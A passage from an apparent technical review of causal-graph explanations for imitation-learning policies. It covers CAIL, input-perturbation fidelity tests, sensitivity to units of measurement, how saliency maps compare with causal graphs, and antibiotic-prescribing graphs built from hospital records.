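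The collapse is worrying because a builder with hospital records would have no true graph to compare against. Zhao and colleagues do not report how well the versions with three rounds predicted actions. If they predicted well, checking their predictions would not reveal the collapse. A builder would be wise to use a single round, which lowers the AUROC by only 0.02 and makes the graph easier to interpret, because a variable can then influence an action through the graph only if it has its own arrow to that action.

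Other changes mattered less. CAIL's performance was fairly stable when the sparsity penalty's weight was between 0.00001 and 0.001, but above 0.1 the penalty removed correct arrows and performance dropped sharply. CAIL performed best when the acyclicity penalty's starting strength was between 0.00001 and 0.0005. The researchers did not test CAIL without this constraint, so the experiment can't show whether it helps. On ten oscillators with a fixed graph, about 1,000 recorded steps were enough for most of the improvement, while graphs that switched needed more.

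Zhao and colleagues did not test the effect of varying the number of templates, removing the loss that ties templates to clusters, or removing the direct input from the previous action. The last two tests would have been particularly useful because they bear on whether the arrows fully explain the policy.

No one appears to have independently replicated these results. The workshop version, *Dynamic Causal Discovery in Imitation Learning*, reported tests on simulated data and MIMIC-IV, but it comes from the same group as the full paper by Zhao and colleagues. The ACM Digital Library listed two citations of the full paper as of 30 December 2025.

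### Changing the imitator's inputs

A fidelity test needs no true graph and no expert, only the trained imitator and some recorded situations:

1. Choose recorded moments, preferably from many different trajectories, and note the imitator's most probable action at each.
2. Replace one input with its value at another randomly chosen moment, and keep the other inputs as they were. If the policy has a memory, replace that input's past values too.
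3. Run the imitator again and count the moments at which its action changes. Let everything inside the policy respond, including CAIL's choice of template.
4. Repeat this for every input, including the previous action.
5. Compare the counts with the arrows. An input with no arrow should never change the action, and an input with an arrow should change it sometimes.

Using the most probable action avoids counting changes that come only from a policy's random choices. Comparing the action probabilities would also reveal smaller effects.

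Suppose a builder runs this test on a CAIL imitator that drives a car, using 1,000 moments. The counts below are invented. The third column is needed because a random replacement often has the same value as the original, as with UnCLe's shuffling.

| Input | Arrow to braking | Moments with a new value | Changed actions | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's report | 0.7 | 295 | 59 | 20% |
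| Distance to the car in front | 0.4 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Brake light | None | 180 | 126 | 70% |
| Radio volume | None | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The camera's arrow passes the test. The brake light has no arrow, but it changes the action at 70% of the moments where its value differs, so the graph is wrong about the imitator. The light may affect the action by changing which template is chosen. The radio also has no arrow, and the test result is consistent with that. The radio's true rate of influence is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, at least in situations like these.

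The result for distance is less clear. Its arrow has a substantial weight, but changing the distance almost never changes the imitator's action. The builder should look at the three moments when it did. If the new distance was under five metres each time, the imitator may use distance only in emergencies, and a further test with short distances would show whether it does. Otherwise, the weight probably overstates the influence of distance.

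She can also test the whole graph by simultaneously replacing all the inputs that have no arrow to the action. If the graph is right, the action should stay the same. To judge the result, she can compare it with the result for a random graph that has the same number of arrows, much as de Haan and colleagues did when they checked their graph for Pong.

If only recordings of the imitator are available, prediction provides a weaker check. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* uses the local Markov property of causal graphs, which implies that once an action's direct causes are known, the other inputs provide no further information about it. The builder can fit one model that predicts the imitator's action from only the inputs with arrows to it, and another that uses every input. If the second predicts better, an arrow is probably missing.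 CausalXRL tested action prediction only with the first kind of model.

### Impossible combinations and duplicate inputs

Changing one input at a time can create situations that never occur. If the builder turns the brake light on but leaves the previous action as "not braking", the inputs describe a car with faulty wiring. Similarly, changing only a patient's systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) could put it below the diastolic pressure (the lower one). The imitator never trained on such cases, so its response to them may be a poor guide to its behaviour with real patients.

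One remedy is to take the replacement value from a moment when the other inputs had similar values. This can't create a false arrow if the policy has no randomness, because the other inputs keep their original values and any change in the action must come from the replaced input. However, it makes the test less sensitive and can't separate two inputs that always have the same value. The builder can treat such inputs as one node and change them together, as with the two blood pressures.

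Unrealistic cases are still worth testing if they could happen after deployment. If the bulb burns out, the brake light stays off even when the car has just braked. An imitator that stops braking as a result is dangerous, even if no demonstration includes that failure. It is best to report realistic and unrealistic cases separately so that readers can judge which ones matter.

Duplicate inputs can hide an influence. If the imitator receives three copies of the same signal and brakes when at least two of them are on, changing any one copy never changes the action, even though the signal completely determines it. Strongly correlated inputs should therefore be tested together as well as separately.

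### Random seeds and the sparsity penalty

A graph that changes when the builder repeats the procedure is a poor basis for an explanation. The standard deviations that Zhao and colleagues report do not show whether the arrows stay the same between runs, since two graphs can have the same AUROC and contain different arrows. To check this, the builder should train with several random seeds and count how often each arrow appears.

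For a post-hoc graph, the policy stays the same across runs, so if two runs produce different graphs, at least one is wrong. CAIL is harder to judge because each run also trains a new imitator. One imitator may have learned to use the light and another the camera, in which case their graphs should differ. Running the input test on each imitator shows whether its graph is right. The templates also have no fixed order, so the builder has to match them across runs before comparing them.

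A builder can also vary the sparsity penalty, training with weights of, say, 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, and mark the arrows that appear at every weight. An arrow that disappears at 0.001 may still be real, but the builder should label it as less certain.

### Units of measurement

The choice of units can also change a graph, as *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed for NOTEARS, the method from which CAIL takes its test for loops. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus its own noise. Variance therefore tends to increase from causes to effects, and the variances alone can be enough to guess an arrow's direction.

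Suppose A has variance 1, and B equals A plus independent noise that also has variance 1, so B has variance 2. NOTEARS prefers the graph with the smaller total squared error, which is the variance of the first variable plus the variance that remains in the second once the first is known:

- A → B: 1 + 1 = 2
- B → A: 2 + 0.5 = 2.5

The correct direction wins. Now suppose someone records A in units ten times smaller, such as millimetres instead of centimetres. The numbers become ten times larger and their variance a hundred times larger:

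- A → B: 100 + 1 = 101
- B → A: 2 + 50 = 52

The wrong direction wins, although nothing has changed except the units.

Reisach and colleagues measure how well variances agree with causal order using varsortability, the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a larger variance than the one they start from. In their simulations, it averaged more than 0.94. They wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to choose each variable's causes from those before it. On the raw data, this method matched NOTEARS. When they standardised the data, giving every variable a variance of 1, NOTEARS performed far worse. In a real set of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

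Researchers still dispute the cause of the decline. *Sortability of Time Series Data* (Lohse and Wahl, 2024) reports that Ng and others object that NOTEARS assumes equal noise in every variable. Standardising breaks this assumption, so Ng and others argue that nobody should have expected NOTEARS to do well afterwards. Under either explanation, the builder's choice of units can determine the graph's arrows.

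Lohse and Wahl found the same pattern in simulated time series, mostly due to influences within a single time step. In real data, variances tended to decrease along the causal order in river flow measurements and to increase in those from a physical test apparatus. They conclude that units may contain real causal information. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) concludes from the same two datasets that the patterns in simulated data are unrealistic. Both conclusions may be right, but someone building a graph cannot use variances to orient arrows without knowing in advance whether they increase or decrease along the causal order.

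It is unclear how much this problem affects CAIL. The theory covers linear models, although Reisach and colleagues found similar patterns in some nonlinear simulations. CAIL is nonlinear, and its arrows run forward in time, so it has less need to infer their direction. The oscillator results are also somewhat reassuring. If the variances had revealed the answer, DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series, should have done well, but it scored only 0.63, 0.57 and 0.55 on the three fixed graphs, though its linear model may have failed for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues report neither the varsortability of their data nor whether they standardised it.

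Units can also affect CAIL through the sparsity penalty. CAIL multiplies each state variable by learned weights before sending it along the arrows. Measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres makes its values 100 times larger, so a much weaker arrow can carry the same message and incur a smaller penalty. Training could compensate by shrinking the learned weights, but it isn't guaranteed to. Reisach and colleagues likewise find that such penalties work properly only when the variables have comparable scales.

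The safest course is to standardise the numerical inputs before training and note this beside the graph. Standardising does not remove every artefact. Reisach and colleagues show that correlations in simulated chains can still reveal the causal order. The builder can also multiply one input by 10, retrain with the same seeds and see which arrows change. If more arrows change than between ordinary runs with different seeds, the graph depends partly on the units. The check is easier for a post-hoc graph, because the builder rescales only the recordings used to fit it. The policy stays the same, so every arrow should too.

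## Reading the graph, and how it differs from a saliency map

Many people who use a tested graph will be more familiar with saliency maps. A saliency map covers one decision and a graph covers the whole policy, so the two can seem to conflict even when both are correct.

### How saliency methods score an input

Gradient methods measure how quickly the policy's output changes when an input changes slightly. If f(x) is the policy's output for the chosen action in state x, then

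gradient saliency of input i = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|.

One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives the slopes for all the inputs at once. Occlusion methods hide part of the input and run the policy again:

occlusion saliency of input i = |f(x) − f(x with input i hidden)|.

Occlusion can hide part of an image by blurring a small region, covering it with grey, or painting over an object in the background colour. It takes longer because the policy has to run again for each region.

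Suppose an imitator brakes with probability σ(4L + O − 2), where L is 1 if the brake light is on, O is 1 if the camera reports a pedestrian, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) as before. When both are on, the probability is 95%, and its slopes are 0.18 for the light and 0.05 for the camera's report, a ratio of four to one. Switching off the light lowers the probability by 68 percentage points, and switching off the camera's report lowers it by 7, a ratio of nearly ten to one. Both methods rank the light first, but the ratios differ because a slope measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, while occlusion removes the input completely.

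The score also depends on what replaces the hidden input. If hiding the light means setting it to off, a light that is already off has an occlusion score of zero, even though switching it on when the camera reports nobody would raise the chance of braking from 12% to 88%. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that the results of tests that hide parts of an image depend on the size of the hidden regions and on what replaces them. It also reviews earlier work on image classifiers, in which some saliency methods responded little to what the network had learned and several ranked features hardly better than chance.

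### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents that play video games. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. In all 46, the researchers treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three claims.

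The researchers then tested three explanations of this kind on Atari games. Their software let them change the game itself, for example by moving an enemy, instead of only blurring pixels. One explanation concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map is bright around it, so observers have concluded that the agent aims at tunnels. If it does, moving the wall sideways should move the bright area with the tunnel. But the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

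In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score barely changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were only 0.04 to 0.27. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not which changes to the score would lower its reward.

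Enemies in the same game also seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, with no consistent direction. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but do not explain it.

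These experiments are stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. The map of each Breakout frame could be accurate if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in only some positions. People go wrong when they infer a general rule from the scores for a few frames. A causal graph gives a general rule that someone can test. People can over-interpret a graph too, since no arrow in it represents "aiming at a tunnel". The evidence comes from two games and one kind of agent, which learned by trial and error rather than from an expert.

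A saliency map is hard to check when nobody knows how the agent makes its choices. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that the creators of one well-known method for Atari agents verified it only in a case where they had inserted the important feature themselves. De Haan and colleagues' check on Pong has the same limitation, because they had added the digit showing the previous action. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in a form that gradient methods can analyse, so that people can compare a map with a mechanism they fully understand, although this mechanism is the console's rather than a policy's.

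A newer evaluation, *Embodied Interpretability*, used a robot policy trained on demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues altered only irrelevant parts of the camera images in 1,000 episodes, then measured whether the saliency map changed more when the robot's action changed more. Across three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their own scores, which come from blurring random patches, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention scores, and 0.33 to 0.47 for scores based on the size of the network's internal vectors. The blurring method had an advantage because it defines saliency by changes in the action, which the test also measures. The researchers did not test gradient maps. Their method is also slow, taking about 5.2 seconds to explain a decision that the policy makes in 0.08 seconds.

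A saliency map can be useful without being a full explanation. In *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used gradient saliency to protect the important parts of training images while blending unrelated pictures into the rest. They tested the robot policies in simulated scenes with new backgrounds or distracting objects. Success rates were 14 percentage points below the ordinary policies' rate in familiar scenes, compared with 24 points below when the researchers blended the pictures in evenly and 60 points below when they only cropped the images at random. The maps must therefore have contained some information about which regions the task required.

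### When either input is enough

Suppose an imitator brakes if the camera detects a pedestrian *or* the brake light is on. When both are true, switching off either input changes nothing, so an occlusion map scores both at zero. Someone reading only this map would conclude that neither input matters, although together they determine the braking. Gradients have the same problem. If O stands for the pedestrian input and L for the brake light, a smooth version of the rule is 1 − (1 − O)(1 − L). Its slope with respect to O is 1 − L, which is zero whenever the light is on.

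The graph has both O → B and L → B because each input changes the action when the other is off. But an imitator that brakes only if the camera detects a pedestrian *and* the light is on has the same graph. The table gives the occlusion scores for both imitators, where hiding an input means switching it off.

| Camera, light | "Or" imitator | Scores (O, L) | "And" imitator | Scores (O, L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
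| Off, off | Doesn't brake | 0, 0 | Doesn't brake | 0, 0 |
| On, off | Brakes | 1, 0 | Doesn't brake | 0, 0 |
| Off, on | Brakes | 0, 1 | Doesn't brake | 0, 0 |
| On, on | Brakes | 0, 0 | Brakes | 1, 1 |

The light is on whenever the car braked one step earlier, so the "or" imitator can never stop braking once it has started, and the "and" imitator can never start braking. The arrows alone don't show which rule the imitator follows. The saliency map for the last row does, so one local map contains information that the whole graph lacks. When an action has only a few causes, the builder can print a table of what the imitator does for each combination of the causes' values.

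Hiding several inputs at once also helps. Suppose a builder starts from the state where the camera's report and the light are both on, and switches each input off at random in 30% of runs. An input's score is how often the action changes in the runs that hide it. For the "or" imitator, the camera's report scores 0.3, because the action changes only if the light is hidden too. An irrelevant input such as the radio scores 0.09, because 9% of the runs that hide it also hide both the camera's report and the light. Random masking therefore detects both causes, but it also gives irrelevant inputs a small score.

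### What averaging recovers

If the four rows of the table are equally common, each input's average score is ¼ under either rule, and the radio's would be zero. Saliency averaged over enough varied states can therefore find the direct arrows into an action and rank them. The input-changing test in the previous section is a version of this.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency scores of all the inputs that belong to one object, such as the pixels of the paddle in Pong, and average the total over a set of recorded states. When the input is a list of measurements, each state variable gets its own average. The researchers caution that these averages alone cannot establish that the policy uses an object, so they also change the environment and observe the agent's behaviour.

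This weakens the case for a causal graph. A builder who only wants to know which inputs an imitator responds to can average occlusion scores on the finished policy, which is much less work than training CAIL. A graph can also show the paths between variables. For the imitator that copies the brake light, an averaged map would correctly rank the light first, but it would omit the arrow from the previous braking to the light, which explains why the car never starts to brake.

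A graph can also show how the variables that affect a policy's actions change between stages. Suppose kidney function affects every choice of drug in the last tenth of an illness, but none before then. Its average saliency score over the whole illness is a tenth of what it would be if it always mattered, so it may look unimportant, whereas CAIL could give it a strong arrow in one template. A builder could also average the saliency scores separately for each stage, though both this approach and CAIL require someone to define the stages first.

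### Comparison with a decision tree

A decision tree trained to reproduce a policy's choices shows how the inputs combine. For the "or" imitator, the tree predicts braking if the camera reports a pedestrian, and otherwise only if the light is on; the tree for the "and" imitator is different. If the policy depends on a numerical input, the tree also gives the threshold, such as ten metres for a policy that brakes when the car in front is closer than that.

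Decision trees become hard to read when many inputs matter together. Suppose an imitator brakes if at least three of six warning signs are on. A tree that reproduces this rule exactly has 34 questions and 35 endpoints. The causal graph needs six arrows and is easier to read, partly because it leaves out the rule.

A tree that turns states into actions also has no arrows between state variables or from an action to its consequences. If the builder fits it to recordings in which the light and the previous braking always have the same value, it may use the wrong one. In later work, Madumal and colleagues combined a tree for the policy with a graph for the consequences of its actions. This division seems sensible for a builder who needs to explain both.

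### Three graphs of antibiotic prescribing

CAIL's most detailed real-world example comes from the MIMIC-IV records of the 8,284 comorbidity patients. Zhao and colleagues used 11 symptoms as state variables and 14 drugs as actions, so each of the three templates has 25 nodes and 154 possible arrows from symptoms to drugs. The published drawings show only some of the nodes and the strongest arrows, with thicker lines for larger weights. The researchers don't explain how they chose the nodes or where they set the cut-off for arrows.

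All three templates contain the strong arrows mentioned at the start, from severe liver disease to meropenem and tobramycin, and another from a variable called "gcs_unable" to vancomycin. GCS stands for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how well patients open their eyes, speak and move. The researchers describe the variable as a measure of consciousness, but it probably marks patients whose speech the staff couldn't assess, for instance because of a breathing tube. The paper's introduction uses an arrow from severe liver disease to vancomycin as its example, but the case study does not mention that arrow.

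The third template also has arrows from earlier use of drugs for mild sepsis to drugs for severe sepsis. Zhao and colleagues associate this template with more severe illness, and they relate the arrows to a rule that doctors must try milder drugs first because of antibiotic resistance. But doctors would also switch to a stronger drug if the milder one failed, even without such a rule. It is also unclear from CAIL's detailed equations whether an arrow from one drug to another can carry information about earlier prescriptions.

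Zhao and colleagues judged the arrows in the graphs against what doctors told them about sepsis. The doctors said that meropenem, tobramycin and vancomycin are typically used for severe sepsis, and ceftriaxone, levofloxacin and metronidazole for mild sepsis. They also helped define some rules based on how sepsis develops. Zhao and colleagues do not report that the doctors rated individual arrows, or how many arrows conflicted with the rules.

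This is weak evidence. If each of the three symptom-to-drug arrows had pointed to one of the six named drugs at random, all three would have pointed to a drug for severe sepsis one time in eight. Choosing which nodes to draw could make such a match more likely. A better test would mix CAIL's arrows with random ones and ask doctors to rate them without knowing which arrows were CAIL's. Even then, the doctors would be judging whether an arrow makes medical sense. An imitator can recommend a drug for a reason that makes no medical sense, and a correct graph would have to include that reason.

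### Three explanations for one arrow

Suppose changing the "gcs_unable" input changes how often the imitator recommends vancomycin, so the arrow is correct for the imitator. The imitator could have learned this connection from the physicians' prescriptions in several ways.

The arrow may reflect a real medical reason. The physicians may have treated a patient's inability to respond as a sign of dangerous infection and chosen a stronger drug because of it. A graph of the physicians' own decisions would then have the same arrow.

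The arrow could also reflect a prescribing habit. A ward might give vancomycin to every patient with a breathing tube. The patient's condition would still affect the prescription, but the imitator would have learned a local custom, which might be wrong for a hospital with different patients or bacteria.

Or the physicians may have responded to an unrecorded factor, such as a laboratory result that was positive more often in patients with breathing tubes. That result would be a hidden confounder, and the physicians' graph would have no arrow from the patient's speech to the drug. The imitator would rely on speech only because its data lacked the laboratory result.

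More of the same records may not distinguish between these explanations, but other evidence could. Asking physicians about two written cases that differ only in whether the patient can respond would show whether they consider responsiveness. Comparing wards with different routines could reveal a habit. If laboratory results are available, the builder can add them and train again. If an arrow then disappears, it was probably standing in for those results.

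### Whether causal explanations help people

Zhang and colleagues tested their method, CausalXRL, with eight experienced strategy-game players. In one part of the study, the players looked at a position in MicroRTS and answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. They got all eight answers right with CausalXRL's local causal models, but only four of eight without them, even though they could then see SHAP scores for the inputs and look back at earlier positions. Each player answered different questions under the two conditions.

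The researchers present this result as suggestive because the study was too small for statistical comparisons. If each player answered one question under each condition, as the totals imply, four did better with the local models and none did worse. By chance alone, four such differences would all point the same way one time in eight. The questions may also have favored the local models. One example question was how the agent would counter the enemy's heavy units, and a local model can contain arrows from the agent's own units to the enemy's heavy units, which nearly give the answer.

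The prediction test used local models, each covering a single position. The players compared the global graph with causal links they had noticed themselves and rated it on a five-point scale, but they did not make predictions from it. The study therefore doesn't show that a graph of the whole policy helps people predict behaviour.

| Rating | Global graph | Local models |
|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the agents | 4.50 | 4.63 |
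| Satisfying | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Contained enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |

One player wanted the global graph to indicate whether each effect was positive or negative. The same player at first thought the feedback loop between heavy and ranged units was a contradiction, and recognised the trade-off only after the experimenter explained it. Graphs that contain loops should therefore come with a short guide to reading them.

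The players also rated the local models highly for trust, with averages between 4.00 and 4.75. High trust is desirable only if people would trust a wrong graph less. The study did not test this, but a builder could do so by showing some users a graph with a few false arrows.

Madumal and colleagues ran a larger study of their action influence models, in which 120 people watched agents play StarCraft II. Participants given causal explanations predicted the agents' actions better than those given the comparison explanations. The causal explanations concerned particular actions and came from a graph the researchers had drawn by hand. The result supports explaining actions by their causes and effects, but it doesn't show that people can read a learned graph of a whole policy.

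### What an arrow does and does not mean

If a graph of an imitator has passed the input-changing test, an arrow from a state variable to an action means that changing that variable alone changes the action in at least some situations. The arrow doesn't show how often this happens or how the variable combines with others. It also doesn't show that the expert had the same reason, that the reason is a good one, or that the action will have the intended effect. An arrow between two state variables needs a separate test, because the imitator chooses neither variable.

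A missing arrow is harder to interpret. In a drawing, its weight may be zero or merely below the cut-off, and if the variable is missing too, the reader can infer nothing about it. In a CAIL graph, even a weight of exactly zero rules out only a direct message from the variable to the action. A reader may conclude that a variable has no influence if the network never receives it or anything that carries the same information. If the network does receive it, the best evidence that it has no influence is that changing it, alone and together with related inputs, left the action the same in many varied situations.

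An arrow's thickness is a rough guide to which arrows in one trained model to examine first. It doesn't measure the probability that the arrow is real. In a CAIL graph it doesn't measure the size of the effect either, because later layers of the network can strengthen, weaken or reverse the message's effect. A thick arrow from severe liver disease to meropenem therefore doesn't establish that the imitator recommends the drug more often to such patients. The numbers on CausalXRL's local arrows give the sign and size of an effect, but only for a standard change in one situation. To show how much an arrow matters, the builder can print beside it the share of decisions that changed when she changed the variable, and the direction of those changes.
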